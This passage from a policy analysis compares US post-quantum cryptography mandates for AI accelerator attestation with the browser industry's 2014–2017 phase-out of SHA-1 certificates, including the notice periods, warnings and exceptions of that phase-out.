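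Enforcement relies on reporting as well as purchasing. Each national security system has an authorising official, who decides whether it may operate and must report any deviation from CNSA 2.0 to the NSA, even under an approved exception. A system stays on the list of quantum-vulnerable systems as long as any component needs an old algorithm to work securely, even if its validation is still good. These reporting rules seem worth copying for AI chips, because a regulator that let some old chips keep attesting would still know how many there were and where.

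### Hardware roots of trust

The NSA regards firmware signing as more urgent than other uses of signatures because, as NIST's draft also said, many devices can't change how they check firmware after manufacture. A quantum-resistant root of trust, the built-in key for this check, may be needed years before the rest of the system switches. The NSA expected makers to build one into some long-lived products as early as 2025, and preferred that they use LMS or XMSS immediately instead of waiting for validated versions of ML-DSA.

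This advice does not cover device keys. A maker could follow it completely, protecting the start-up process with an LMS key, and still ship a chip with an ECDSA device key. The chip would be protected against forged firmware, but its reports could still be forged. Buyers who ask only whether an accelerator has "quantum-safe secure boot" will not learn what kind of device key it uses.

The two kinds of key also require different tests. For a product that only checks LMS or XMSS signatures, the NSA accepts a test of the algorithm alone. A chip that signs reports will probably need more than that, since the NSA usually requires validation of the whole cryptographic module, including its key management and physical security. The long queue that Ivezic describes is for module validation.

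### What Executive Order 14412 requires

President Trump signed the executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026) on 22 June 2026. The Federal Register (2026) lists it as Executive Order 14412, but some early commentary, such as Faulkner's *What OMB M-26-15 Means for Federal Migration* (2026), numbers it 14409.

The order gives the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the president, 90 days to issue guidance requiring agencies to use post-quantum cryptography for key exchange by 31 December 2030 and for digital signatures by 31 December 2031. Both deadlines apply only to *high value assets* and *high impact systems*. High value assets are information or systems that agencies have designated as such under an earlier OMB memorandum. High impact systems are those where an agency has rated the possible harm from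 a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability as "high". The order excludes national security systems from the inventory that agencies must review and leaves the migration of those systems to the NSA, whose director must report on it to the president every year.

The order reaches companies through the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most federal purchases. The council that maintains the FAR has 180 days, until 19 December 2026, to propose a rule that would make "covered contractors" comply with NIST's cryptographic standards, including the post-quantum ones, by 31 December 2030. The order does not define covered contractors or state that they must give up the old algorithms. ECDSA is part of a NIST standard, FIPS 186-5, and NIST plans only to deprecate it after 2030, so a contractor that still signed with ECDSA in 2031 might be in compliance. The council will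 have to settle both points in the rule.

Two clauses common in executive orders weaken the deadlines. Agencies must carry out the order "subject to the availability of appropriations", so if Congress doesn't fund new hardware, an agency has a good excuse to keep the old. The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a vendor that redesigned its chips in time couldn't sue an agency for continuing to buy from a competitor that didn't. Pressure to meet the deadlines has to come from OMB, or from contract terms once the FAR rule is final.

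### What the government has delivered so far

OMB's guidance was due by 20 September 2026, but OMB issued it on 24 June, two days after the order, as memorandum M-26-15, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). HSToday's *OMB Issues Federal Roadmap for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration* infers that the planning was already complete. This inference is well supported, since Washington Technology's *OMB draft memo sets agency and vendor quantum security standards* (2025) reported on a draft in July 2025. In the final text, OMB lists five phases of migration in the body but asks agencies in an appendix for milestones for "all three", which looks like a remnant of earlier drafting.

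OMB keeps the 2031 date for signatures and extends it to other systems with highly sensitive data and to any that an agency considers particularly vulnerable to quantum attack. For all other systems, agencies have until 2035 and may take account of risk and of what they can buy. Agencies must identify systems that cannot support post-quantum or hybrid cryptography and prioritize them for replacement or decommissioning. National security systems are again excluded.

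OMB's technical appendix requires agencies to migrate device attestation to post-quantum algorithms so that attackers cannot impersonate devices. Neither the order nor the NSA's FAQ mentions attestation by name. OMB probably had in mind laptops and servers that must prove their condition before joining an agency's network, since it mentions the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in most of them, but not GPUs. The wording is still broad enough to include a GPU that proves its condition before receiving a secret. OMB sets no separate date for attestation, so the date depends on the system the device belongs to.

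Agencies had to submit their migration plans by 22 October 2026. OMB does not require them to publish the plans, and the NSA's annual report goes to the president, so outsiders will have trouble measuring progress. Public information suggests the migration is at an early stage. *GSA Leads the Transition to Quantum-Resistant Technology* (Pomeroy 2026) describes the work of the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, on identity and building-access systems. In November, four years before the contractor deadline, GSA was still asking vendors which post-quantum products they had, how mature these were and whether NIST had validated them. Executive Gov's *GSA Issues RFI on Post-Quantum Cryptography Readiness* reports that answers were due on 7 December and that GSA had not committed to buying anything.

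As far as is publicly known, the council had not proposed the acquisition rule by then, though it still had a few weeks. It had also been rewriting the entire FAR under another order. According to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), the council published proposals covering 16 parts of the regulation on 18 September, without saying when the final versions would follow. Even if the post-quantum proposal arrives on time, it will not bind contractors until the council has considered comments and issued a final rule, and agencies have put the new clause into contracts.

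The military is also looking for ways to keep its hardware. *DOW Seeks Input on Software-Based Post-Quantum Encryption* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the Department of War asked industry for encryption it could install without replacing radios or cryptographic cards. A buyer with a lot of old equipment has reason to seek such software, and to seek exceptions if none works. Agencies that own many AI chips will have the same reason as 2030 approaches.

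### Would an AI accelerator be caught?

The rules for an accelerator that can sign its reports only with ECDSA depend on who uses it and for what. They work out roughly as follows.

| Use of the accelerator | Date | Caught? |
|---|---|---|
| New purchase for a national security system | 1 January 2027 | Yes, if the agency relies on attestation and no profile makes an exception |
| Already installed in a national security system | End of 2030 | Yes, on the same condition, unless the system has a waiver or a running validation |
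| Part of a civilian high value asset or high impact system | End of 2031 | Yes, if the agency relies on attestation and has money to replace it |
| Part of another civilian system | 2035 | Probably, depending on risk and available products |
| Rented from a cloud by a civilian agency | None fixed yet | Depends on the cloud contract and the future FAR rule |
| Bought or rented by a private company | None | No |

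The condition about attestation comes from the purpose of the rules. According to the NSA's FAQ, CNSA 2.0 covers all products that use public standard algorithms in national security systems, which on a literal reading includes any GPU with an ECDSA key. But the duty to buy validated products applies to those an agency acquires to protect information. An agency that buys accelerators for their computing power, keeps them in a guarded building and never requests an attestation report can argue that they don't serve that purpose. If it sends secrets to a GPU only after a successful attestation, however, it is plainly relying on the signature for security.

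This distinction lets an agency comply by keeping an ECDSA-only accelerator and turning attestation off. The accelerator then produces no reports with vulnerable signatures, but the agency also has no remote evidence of the chip's firmware. That may be acceptable for a machine in the agency's own building. A regulator who wanted the evidence would be worse off than before, so a rule for regulatory purposes would have to require a valid attestation as well as forbid the old algorithm.

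Accelerators also have no obvious place in the product lists. OMB tells agencies to require post-quantum cryptography in the product categories that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has identified. CISA's announcement lists cloud services, web software and endpoint security as examples, and MeriTalk adds networking. The NSA's archive of formerly approved products has headings for VPN gateways, e-mail clients and web browsers, among others, but none for GPUs. An accelerator would more likely come under these rules as part of a server or cloud service, and the evaluator might then check the server's network connections but not the GPU's certificate chain.

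*CNSA2 Cert and CRL Profile* (Jenkins, 2026), which sets out how certificates and revocation lists should use the CNSA 2.0 algorithms, was also still a draft in July 2026. That version expires on 6 January 2027, five days after the purchasing date. The NSA expects new systems to support CNSA 2.0 once the standards for the relevant technology are ready, and a chip maker could cite that condition to ask for more time.

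The deadlines are hardest to apply to rented chips. OMB's first instruction covers systems that agencies "own or operate", and an agency that rents GPUs by the hour may neither own nor operate the hardware. OMB tells agencies to agree with their approved cloud providers on who is responsible for each part of the migration. CISA and the Department of War will lead the migration of cloud services that more than one agency uses. None of this sets a date for the provider's chips. The FAR rule could set a deadline of the end of 2030 if the council counts cloud providers as covered contractors and includes their GPUs in what they must bring into compliance. The position is clearer for classified work. Ivezic argues that a commercial cloud becomes subject to CNSA 2.0 when it runs such work for a defence agency. This fits the 2030 phase-out, in which the NSA includes services as well as equipment.

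A chip maker who wants to serve all these buyers with one design faces conflicting advice on hybrid signatures. NIST will allow a combination of ECDSA and ML-DSA even after 2035. OMB leaves the choice to each agency, though it calls hybrids an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap". The NSA tells owners of national security systems not to use hybrids unless it recommends a specific one, because the added complexity causes errors and forces a second migration. The safest design would let the verifier request an ML-DSA-87 signature alone, with a certificate chain that uses ML-DSA-87 up to the root.

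Private customers get a compliant chip only if the maker does not make a separate version for government. The NSA says it is not using these requirements to dictate algorithms to anyone outside national security systems, though it recognises that others may adopt them. A cloud provider could put its compliant accelerators in its government regions and keep the older ones in its commercial data centres, where NVIDIA's verification service could keep accepting their attestation reports.

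## How browsers ended trust in SHA-1 certificates

The US government can refuse to buy a chip, but it can't make private verifiers refuse the chip's attestations. Browser makers had that kind of power over the web because the browser acts as the verifier, checking a secure website's certificate when someone visits. Between 2014 and 2017, Google, Mozilla and Microsoft used this check to end trust in website certificates that relied on the hash function SHA-1. They completed the process, so we can compare what they announced with what happened.

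Companies called certificate authorities (CAs) issue website certificates, and each browser or operating system has a list of the CA roots it accepts. CAs and browser makers agree on common rules, the Baseline Requirements, in a voluntary group called the CA/Browser Forum.

### What a collision lets a forger do

A CA signs the hash of a certificate rather than the certificate itself. A collision is a pair of different files with the same hash, so a signature on one file also fits the other. A forger could exploit this in three steps:

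1. The forger prepares two certificates. One is harmless and names a website that the forger really owns. The other names a bank's website, or declares the forger to be a CA. The forger adjusts meaningless data in both until their hashes match.
2. The forger asks a CA to sign the harmless certificate. The CA confirms that the forger owns the site, and signs.
3. The forger copies the signature onto the other certificate, and browsers accept it.

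When Microsoft (2013) announced its policy, it warned that an attacker could produce additional certificates with the same signature as an original. The attacker never learns the CA's private key, so each forgery needs a new collision and a CA that still signs SHA-1 hashes. The attacker also has to predict everything the CA will fill in, such as the serial number. A collision doesn't help an attacker copy the signature from a certificate that an honest site already has. That would require finding a second file that matches an existing hash, which is far harder than finding any two files whose hashes match.

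A forger who relies on SHA-1 collisions must trick a CA into signing a certificate, but an attacker who recovers a signing key with Shor's algorithm can sign anything at any time without anyone's help. Stopping issuance therefore protects much more against collisions than against a quantum computer. Once no CA signs SHA-1 hashes, only forgeries from before the stop remain dangerous. If a chip maker stops producing ECDSA-only chips, an attacker can still recover the keys of chips already sold.

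The two cases also differ in how they can treat root certificates. Browser makers let CAs keep their SHA-1 roots because, as Google (2014) explained, browsers recognise a root by its identity and don't rely on its signature. A chip maker can't use this reasoning to exempt an ECDSA root, because a quantum attacker could compute the private key from the public key in the root certificate, whatever signature the certificate carries.

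As long as browsers accepted SHA-1, a forger could present a SHA-1 certificate for any site, even one whose real certificate used SHA-256. Websites therefore could not protect themselves by switching to a better hash function. Ending the issuance of SHA-1 certificates would not have been enough without a date after which browsers rejected them.

### Eight years of advice before a date

A SHA-1 hash has 160 bits, so trying files at random should produce a collision after about 2^80 attempts. Peteroy (2013), in *Security Advisory 2880823*, listed the attacks that had lowered this number. In 2005 researchers published one that needed 2^69 steps, about 2,000 times fewer. By 2012 a collision between two files that begin identically took 2^61 steps. The more useful kind, in which the forger chooses two different beginnings, such as two site names, still took 2^77.1. Peteroy compared this with the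 history of MD5, an older hash function. In 2006 researchers found the more useful kind of MD5 collision in 2^49 steps, and by 2009 they had reduced this to 2^39 and used such a collision to create a fake certificate authority.

The first response to the SHA-1 attacks came in 2011, when the CA/Browser Forum recommended in its Baseline Requirements that CAs move away from SHA-1 as soon as possible, but set no deadline. The recommendation had little effect, and two years later SHA-1 still accounted for over 98% of certificates issued worldwide, according to a Microsoft estimate quoted in *Microsoft, RC4 and SHA-1* (West and St Sauver, 2013).

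On 12 November 2013, Microsoft gave CAs in its root programme until 1 January 2016 to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates for websites and software signing. Windows would stop accepting the website certificates a year later. Microsoft decides which CA roots Windows trusts, so CAs had good reason to comply. Replying to readers' comments on Microsoft's *SHA1 Deprecation Policy*, a member of staff explained that websites got the extra year because they would take longer to switch. Microsoft expected to stop accepting untimestamped software signatures on or after 1 January 2016, but gave "no warranties on the exact date".

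Microsoft also planned to review the schedule in mid-2015. According to InfoQ (2013), it could move the dates earlier if experts no longer thought SHA-1 could withstand attempts to match an existing hash, or later if a significant share of systems, particularly embedded devices, couldn't switch. In the e-mails that led to his draft of a Forum rule, Ben Wilson of DigiCert, a CA, questioned how the Forum could adopt an exception, and CAs change their systems, in the six months between the review and the issuance stop (Wilson, 2014, *SHA1 Deprecation Ballot*).

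In his draft, Wilson told CAs to advise customers that Windows would stop accepting SHA-1 certificates on 1 January 2017 "or sooner if the algorithm becomes vulnerable to cryptographic attack". He attributed this to Microsoft, but the wording is his paraphrase, and the Forum left it out of the rule it finally passed. A clause like this is appealing for chip attestations because it combines a fixed date with a way to act early, but Wilson didn't specify who would decide that the algorithm had become vulnerable, or by what test. By some definitions SHA-1 was already vulnerable in March 2014, since attacks much faster than random search had been public for nine years.

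### Warnings that depended on the expiry date

Google added pressure well before the cut-off. It announced in the Chromium Blog's *Gradually Sunsetting SHA-1* (2014), on 5 September, that its Chrome browser would start marking down sites with SHA-1 certificates that November. How badly a site fared depended on when its certificate expired, and the warnings became worse with each new version of Chrome:

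| Certificate expires | Chrome 39 (November 2014) | Chrome 40 (after the holidays) | Chrome 41 (early 2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2016 | No warning | No warning | No warning |
| January to May 2016 | No warning | No warning | Lock with yellow triangle |
| June to December 2016 | No warning | Lock with yellow triangle | Lock with yellow triangle |
| 2017 or later | Lock with yellow triangle | Blank page icon, as for an unencrypted site | Red X and struck-through "https" |

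These are the versions and dates Google planned. The warnings were in place by December 2015, when the PKI Consortium's *What Will Happen With SHA-1 and Browser Users on January 1st, 2016?* described them as already familiar.

The expiry date worked as a measure of how long a site's owner intended to rely on SHA-1. An owner who planned to switch in time saw no warning or a mild one. But an owner who had bought a three-year certificate in early 2014 faced a red X about a year later, almost two years before any browser would refuse the certificate. Owners could avoid the red X by switching to SHA-256 or getting a SHA-1 certificate with a shorter life. Either choice reduced the number of SHA-1 certificates that would still be valid at the cut-off.

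Commenters on Google's announcement described some of the work this caused. One administrator bought three-year certificates through InCommon, a provider for US universities that did not yet support the newer hash functions. He expected to replace about 50 certificates twice, first with one-year SHA-1 certificates to turn the red X into a yellow triangle, and again once InCommon supported the newer functions. Another commenter had heard that InCommon would offer SHA-2, the family that includes SHA-256, on 22 September, 17 days after the announcement, though InCommon may have planned this earlier. A company that managed servers for clients had more than 40 to fix, and each would take at least an hour.

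Some commenters objected that Google was marking certificates as insecure when nobody could yet forge them, which would teach people to ignore warnings. The objection has some merit, because in 2015 a SHA-1 certificate that expired in 2017 was no easier to forge than one that expired that December, so the red X misled visitors about their immediate risk. Google was using visitors to put pressure on site owners. It justified this by its experience with MD5. When Chrome disabled that hash function, businesses and schools found that their proxy software still used it and had to get updates in a hurry. Google wanted websites to stop using SHA-1 before anyone publicly demonstrated an attack on it.

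Some evidence suggests that owners and CAs responded to the expiry dates. *One million SSL certificates still using "insecure" SHA-1 algorithm* (Mutton, 2015) reports a survey by Netcraft, a company that scans the web. More than 120,000 of the SHA-1 certificates in use in October 2015 had been issued that year, but only 3,900 of them, about 3%, ran past the start of 2017. Many would have been one-year certificates anyway, so the warnings don't fully explain the low share. The method also had limits, since CAs were still issuing SHA-1 certificates in large numbers as long as they could avoid the worst warning.

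A verifier of AI chips couldn't copy Chrome's scheme directly, because a GPU certificate that expires in the year 9999 doesn't indicate how long anyone plans to use the chip. It could grade its warnings by chip model or date of manufacture instead. The warnings would also have to reach a person. An attestation usually ends in a program that accepts or rejects a token, and a program that receives "accepted, but old algorithm" may ignore the warning.

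### The issuance stop

On 16 October 2014, the CA/Browser Forum made Microsoft's ban on new SHA-1 certificates a rule for all its CAs. *Ballot 118* (2014) passed with yes votes from 23 CAs and all four participating browser makers (Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Opera). One CA, SECOM Trust Systems, voted no. From 1 January 2016, CAs could not issue new SHA-1 certificates to websites or to subordinate CAs, the intermediate authorities below a root. They could keep their SHA-1 roots, and could use SHA-1 for another year to sign certificates for their revocation-status services.

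In the same ballot, the Forum advised CAs that from 16 January 2015 they "should not", rather than "must not", issue SHA-1 certificates that would expire after 1 January 2017. Its members explained that software makers were withdrawing support, so anyone who used such a certificate did so at their own risk. The browser makers had in effect already decided, and the Forum aligned its rules with their plans.

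Gervase Markham of Mozilla pointed out one way in which the rule went further than the browsers' own plans. Under those plans, a server could still detect an old browser and send it a SHA-1 certificate, while sending everyone else a newer one. The ballot would prevent this by stopping the supply of SHA-1 certificates. Markham's example was people with an old version of Windows XP who wanted to download Firefox because it supported SHA-256, but couldn't securely reach Mozilla's download page without a browser that already supported it. Markham (2014), in *Ballot 118*, had at first assumed that a website could present only one certificate. It would then have to choose one that new browsers accept, so a ban by the Forum would add little.

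Chips with two device keys would present the same choice. Such a chip could send an ML-DSA report to an up-to-date verifier and an ECDSA report to an old one, which would make the transition easier. But it would also let old verifiers keep accepting ECDSA for years, and those are the verifiers an attacker could deceive.

Little changed for visitors on 1 January 2016, because browsers continued to accept existing SHA-1 certificates. CAs stopped issuing new ones, apart from exceptions and some violations. The PKI Consortium cited an estimate by the web company CloudFlare that 1.69% of browsers, perhaps used by more than 37 million people, did not support SHA-2. Many of these users had already had problems, because most large sites had switched to SHA-2.

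### The earlier date that the browsers considered

Research in 2015 suggested that collisions would be cheaper than people had thought. On 4 November, Pflug wrote in *SHA-1 Deprecation Update* (2015) that Microsoft might refuse SHA-1 certificates as early as June 2016 instead of January 2017, depending on how many sites would break and how soon a collision looked feasible. Mozilla had announced a similar intention. In December, Google said it was considering a cutoff of 1 July 2016, according to CIO's *Google joins Mozilla, Microsoft in pushing for early SHA-1 crypto cutoff*.

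None of the three moved the refusal to an earlier date. Microsoft chose a milder step for the summer of 2016, described in *An update to our SHA-1 deprecation roadmap* (2016). Its browsers removed the lock icon from SHA-1 sites but still loaded them. Microsoft delayed refusal to 14 February 2017, six weeks after the original date, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Plans Valentine's Breakup With SHA-1*, and missed that date too. It had trouble with all its updates that month, and on 15 February Microsoft (2017) postponed the whole monthly security release to 14 March. This may explain why Microsoft missed the February date, but not why it delayed refusal until May.

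The three companies agreed that the risk had grown and could change their own software at will, but they still did not bring the date forward by six months. They had already announced a date, and site owners had bought certificates to fit it. An "or sooner" clause for AI chips would be harder to use, because owners would need to replace hardware. For anyone to act on the clause, it would probably need a prepared list of what happens when the date moves, such as which uses stop first.

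### Refusal by software update

Google enforced the cut-off through an ordinary release of Chrome. Whalley (2016), in *SHA-1 Certificates in Chrome*, explained that version 56 would stop trusting SHA-1 certificates from public CAs, and that no change in Chrome's behaviour would be tied to a calendar date. The change reached Chrome's test versions first and then ordinary users. The SSL Store's *Browser Watch* (2017) reported on 1 February that version 56 had reached the stable channel the week before. Visitors to a site with a SHA-1 certificate now saw a full-page warning instead of the site.

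Mozilla moved more gradually. In *Phasing Out SHA-1 on the Public Web* (2016), it planned to start refusing SHA-1 certificates for a few users of Firefox's beta version from 7 November 2016, see what broke, and extend the refusal in steps. It had reason to be careful, because it had earlier made Firefox show an error for SHA-1 certificates dated after the issuance stop, and then discovered in January 2016 that some users had network appliances intercepting all their connections. As its page *Security/CryptoEngineering/SHA-1* explains, if such an appliance used SHA-1 with a publicly trusted root, any action against SHA-1 affected every site the user tried to visit. Mozilla therefore ran another measurement in December 2016 before going ahead.

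On 23 February 2017, researchers from Google and CWI Amsterdam, a Dutch research institute, published the first practical SHA-1 collision. The same day, Mozilla announced in *The end of SHA-1 on the Public Web* (2017) that Firefox would refuse SHA-1 certificates for all users from the next day. Some users didn't receive settings changes of this kind, and Mozilla staff noted in the bug tracker that for these users the change would take effect only when they upgraded to Firefox 52. On 9 May, Microsoft released updates that made Edge and Internet Explorer 11 block sites with SHA-1 certificates (Microsoft, 2017).

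Browser makers could do this without website owners' agreement. An owner could keep the old certificate on the server, but visitors with an updated browser would see a warning. Each browser applied the rule to whatever certificate it received, so the browser makers did not need to find the remaining SHA-1 sites, contact their owners or revoke the certificates one by one.

SHA-1 certificates could still be used in some cases, however. Mozilla's error page let users continue, and so did Microsoft's, according to InfoQ's *Google, Microsoft, and Mozilla Urge Site Operators to Replace SHA–1 Certificates*. Microsoft's *SHA-1 deprecation countdown* (2016) notes that the change would not affect older versions of Internet Explorer, or other companies' Windows programs by default. Microsoft also limited the change to websites. *Windows Enforcement of SHA1 Certificates* lists software signing, e-mail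 certificates and revocation responses as unaffected. Private certificates, such as those a company issues for its own network, also remained acceptable.

Edge and Internet Explorer kept loading SHA-1 sites for eleven weeks after the public collision. Their users were partly protected because CAs had mostly stopped signing SHA-1 certificates nearly 14 months before the collision, which left a forger with a new collision few places to get a certificate signed. A verifier that was eleven weeks late in refusing ECDSA would have no such protection once someone had a quantum computer able to break it.

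The same method would work for chip attestations, perhaps more easily. NVIDIA could change the rules of its cloud verification service once for every customer who uses it, though customers who run their own verifier would need an update, as browser users did. NVIDIA's incentives would be different, however, because it would be refusing chips it had sold itself, whereas Google and Mozilla were refusing certificates sold by other companies. NVIDIA's customers might ask for a refund or a later deadline.

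### How much SHA-1 use remained at the cut-off

Mozilla could see the effect of the phase-out in telemetry, the usage statistics that Firefox sends to Mozilla. SHA-1's share fell from 3.5% in May 2016 to 0.8% in October. Softpedia's *Firefox 51 to show "Untrusted Connection" error for sites using digital certificates* (2016) describes these as shares of encrypted traffic and puts the 2015 figure at over 50%. According to Softpedia, Mozilla put the share at under 0.1% by the day before the final refusal.

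Telemetry gives popular sites more weight, because every visit counts. That is the right measure for the number of visitors who will see an error, but it hides small sites. Surveys that count each site or certificate once gave higher figures:

| Date | Source of the figure | What it counts | Share still using SHA-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Microsoft | Certificates issued worldwide | Over 98% |
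| 2015 | Firefox telemetry | Encrypted traffic | Over 50% |
| December 2015 | SSL Pulse | 200,000 top sites | About 16% |
| May 2016 | Firefox telemetry | Encrypted traffic | 3.5% |
| October 2016 | Firefox telemetry | Encrypted traffic | 0.8% |
| November 2016 | AffirmTrust | Certificates found online | 2.5% |
| Late 2016 | Venafi | 11 million public sites | 35% |
| February 2017 | Mozilla | Web traffic | Under 0.1% |

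The PKI Consortium reported the SSL Pulse figure, that 84.1% of the top sites supported SHA-2. The 2.5% figure comes from AffirmTrust's *SHA-1 Deprecation 2017*. InfoQ reported the 35% figure from the security firm Venafi, which is hard to reconcile with the others. Venafi said that the most popular sites had mostly switched, which explains part of the gap with telemetry but not the gap with AffirmTrust's count of certificates. Venafi may have included certificates that no browser trusted anyway, such as those that site owners sign themselves.

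Even without Venafi's figure, these numbers don't form a single series, and only the telemetry can be used to measure a trend. It shows a fall of more than three quarters in five months, before any of the three browsers had begun to refuse old certificates. Chrome's warnings, the missing lock icon in Microsoft's browsers, the approaching cut-off and the issuance stop all contributed during that period. The issuance stop worked automatically as certificates expired. A one-year certificate from December 2015 expired in December 2016, and its owner couldn't renew it with SHA-1. Attestation certificates on AI chips would not run out in this way, so a regulator who relied on an issuance stop alone would have to wait for owners to retire the old chips.

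Mozilla could extend its refusal of SHA-1 certificates in steps because it knew from its measurements roughly how many people each step would hurt. A chip maker's verification service could similarly count how many attestations still rely on an old algorithm. Publishing those counts would let outsiders judge whether a request for more time was reasonable.

### The uses that remained until 2026

Browsers ended the use of SHA-1 for ordinary website certificates when they refused to accept it in 2017, but CAs went on using it elsewhere for years. In 2022, the Forum stopped CAs from delegating the signing of revocation responses with SHA-1. In early 2026, some valid subordinate CA certificates still had SHA-1 signatures, and some CAs still signed their lists of revoked certificates with it.

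Members of the CA/Browser Forum voted to end these uses as well in *Ballot SC097* (2026), which closed on 23 January. From 15 September 2026, CAs could not sign new revocation lists with SHA-1 and had to revoke any subordinate CA certificate that still carried a SHA-1 signature. All 26 CAs and four browser makers that voted were in favour, including SECOM, the only opponent in 2014. In the voting thread, which Dickson opened with *Voting Period Begins* (2026), the Taiwanese CA TWCA said it would revoke its SHA-1 subordinate certificate by the deadline. The Forum's rules still allow SHA-1 for labelling a certificate's issuer in status requests, where nobody relies on it as a signature.

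This deadline comes more than nine and a half years after Chrome began refusing SHA-1 certificates. The remaining uses of SHA-1 were in intermediate certificates and revocation responses, which website visitors never see and which an early plan for chip attestations might miss.

### Notice periods

The amount of warning site owners and CAs had varied considerably with which company's announcement they followed. The date to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates was 1 January 2016 in every case, and the period in the last column ends when each company's browser actually refused them.

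| Announcement | Date | Months to issuance stop | Months to actual cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's policy | 12 November 2013 | 26 | 42 |
| Google's graded warnings | 5 September 2014 | 16 | 29 |
| Mozilla's first plan | 23 September 2014 | 15 | 29 |
| Ballot 118 | 16 October 2014 | 15 | None set by the Forum |

Mozilla's date is the publication date of *Phasing Out Certificates with SHA-1 based Signature Algorithms* (2014). The figure of 29 months for Google overstates the notice it gave of refusal, because in 2014 it announced only warnings. Its target date for refusal was public by December 2015, about 13 months before Chrome 56. Owners of long-lived certificates, however, had only about two months between Google's announcement and the first yellow triangle. Ballot SC-097 gave CAs less than eight months, which was reasonable for a small number of certificates held by companies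 that had all had a vote.

In 2013, Microsoft gave 38 months' notice that it would stop accepting SHA-1 certificates, but it didn't stop until May 2017, four months late. One reader of the policy objected that 38 months was too short, since the Forum allowed certificates to last 39. A CA that sold three-year certificates would have to drop SHA-1 almost immediately, or sell certificates that would stop working before they expired. Owners whose certificates ran past May 2017 did have to replace them early, but they could do so in about an hour per server, so a notice period close to the life of the certificate was tolerable. If nobody can replace an AI chip's device key, the notice period should instead be compared with the life of the hardware. For each year the notice falls short of that, a working chip spends a year unable to attest.

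## Exceptions and evasions during the SHA-1 sunset

Most website owners could replace a SHA-1 certificate in about an hour. Replacement was harder for companies whose customers used old phones or card terminals that couldn't process SHA-256, because a new certificate would have cut those customers off. Some of these companies asked for more time, and browser makers granted a few requests. One certificate authority instead helped its customers secretly by backdating certificates. Owners of AI chips with fixed ECDSA keys will probably ask for exceptions too, so it matters what made the approved SHA-1 exceptions safe and whether the same safeguards would work for a chip.

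### Old phones and the "Legacy Verified" certificate

In December 2015, a few weeks before the issuance of SHA-1 certificates was due to stop, CloudFlare and Facebook asked the CA/Browser Forum to create a new type of certificate that could still use SHA-1. In *SHA-1 Deprecation*, Prince, who ran CloudFlare, used the company's figures to report that fewer than 1% of browsers in the United States and Western Europe lacked support for SHA-2, compared with 6.08% in China and over 5% in Cameroon and Yemen. The Register (2015) reported Facebook's estimate that 3 to 7% of all browsers in use couldn't handle SHA-256, most of them in developing countries. Upgrading was not always possible. Some phone carriers made it difficult, and Mozilla saw downloads of Firefox fall when it moved its own site to a SHA-2 certificate, as Markham had feared in 2014.

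Under the proposal, a website could have a "Legacy Verified" certificate only if it sent SHA-256 certificates to every browser that supported them and SHA-1 certificates to the rest. CloudFlare and Facebook already had software that did this, and Twitter supported the idea. SecurityWeek reported that the certificates would end in March 2019 and have serial numbers with more randomness. According to Feisty Duck, which publishes a newsletter on web encryption, Nick Sullivan of CloudFlare argued to the Forum that this randomness would hinder a forger, who has to predict the serial number for a collision to work.

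Ryan Sleevi, who worked on Chrome, opposed the proposal in two long posts, and the ban took effect without the new category. One message on the Forum's list, *Concerns with the proposal for LV certificates*, suggested that companies stock up on SHA-1 certificates before the deadline. Those certificates could last up to 39 months, because the Forum had only advised CAs against issuing ones that ran past the start of 2017. The message argued that the companies would carry the risk themselves. That is only partly true, because a forger can use any CA that still signs SHA-1 hashes to impersonate any site. *I Don't Accept the Risk of SHA-1* raised this objection to a similar request, made on behalf of large enterprise customers who had offered to "accept the risk" of a problem that affected everyone. With stockpiling, the signing did at least end on a fixed date.

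Facebook kept using some SHA-1 certificates for most of 2016. When it gave them up, it said it had served no SHA-1 traffic since early November and had seen "no measurable impact", as SecurityWeek reported. By late 2016, then, the fear of a mass cut-off had proved exaggerated for Facebook, though we can't tell from this how many people would have lost access in January.

A random serial number would not protect AI chip attestations, because an attacker who has a chip's private key does not have to predict anything.

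### Worldpay's forgotten certificates

Worldpay, a large payment processor, accidentally missed the deadline for getting new SHA-1 certificates. One part of the company failed to renew its server certificates in December 2015, when it could still have bought SHA-1 ones valid for a year. In February 2016 it asked browser makers, through its CA, Symantec, to allow nine more SHA-1 certificates. Markham (2016), in *Proposed limited exception to SHA-1 issuance*, told Mozilla's policy list that without them more than 10,000 payment terminals would stop working at the end of the month. About 200,000 devices used the servers. Roughly 90% of them would accept a certificate from an old root that browsers had already dropped, and issuing one required no exception. The other devices did not have that root.

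Shopkeepers and their customers, who had no part in the mistake, stood to lose service. Tim Hollebeek, who knew the payment industry, explained on the list that most older terminals could not receive updates remotely. New software also needed a security audit that nobody could finish in the four days left. Another participant pointed out that CAs had issued large numbers of SHA-1 certificates just before the deadline, with no special safeguards, so nine more would add very little risk. Richard Barnes of Mozilla said that every known attack of this kind needed a hostile applicant, and that Worldpay was a known company with no reason to attack anyone.

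Andrew Ayer objected that an exception would teach other companies not to take deadlines seriously. He noted that Worldpay had revenue of £3.6 billion in 2014 and could send its merchants manual card imprinters by overnight post. Brian Smith, a former Mozilla engineer, added that Mozilla was punishing competitors of Worldpay and Symantec that had spent money or turned down money to comply.

Mozilla approved the request on 24 February, a day after Markham's post, on these conditions:

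- Symantec could issue certificates only for seven named servers.
- It had to enter each one in a public log and announce it.
- No certificate could last more than 90 days or run past the end of 2016.
- Each serial number had to contain at least 80 random bits.
- Symantec's auditor had to confirm that it had issued no other SHA-1 certificates.
- Any further case needed its own request, two weeks in advance.

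Symantec issued seven certificates two days later. By 1 March Mozilla had added them to the list of certificates that Firefox refuses, though the terminals could still use them. Mozilla stressed that it spoke only for its own root programme and that others might still treat the certificates as a violation.

The random serial numbers did the most to prevent a forgery. Logging and revocation did less because, as Ayer pointed out, a forged certificate would be different from the real one and would not appear in the logs or revocation lists. Those two conditions mainly kept the exception small and made it hard for Symantec to issue more certificates than Mozilla had agreed to.

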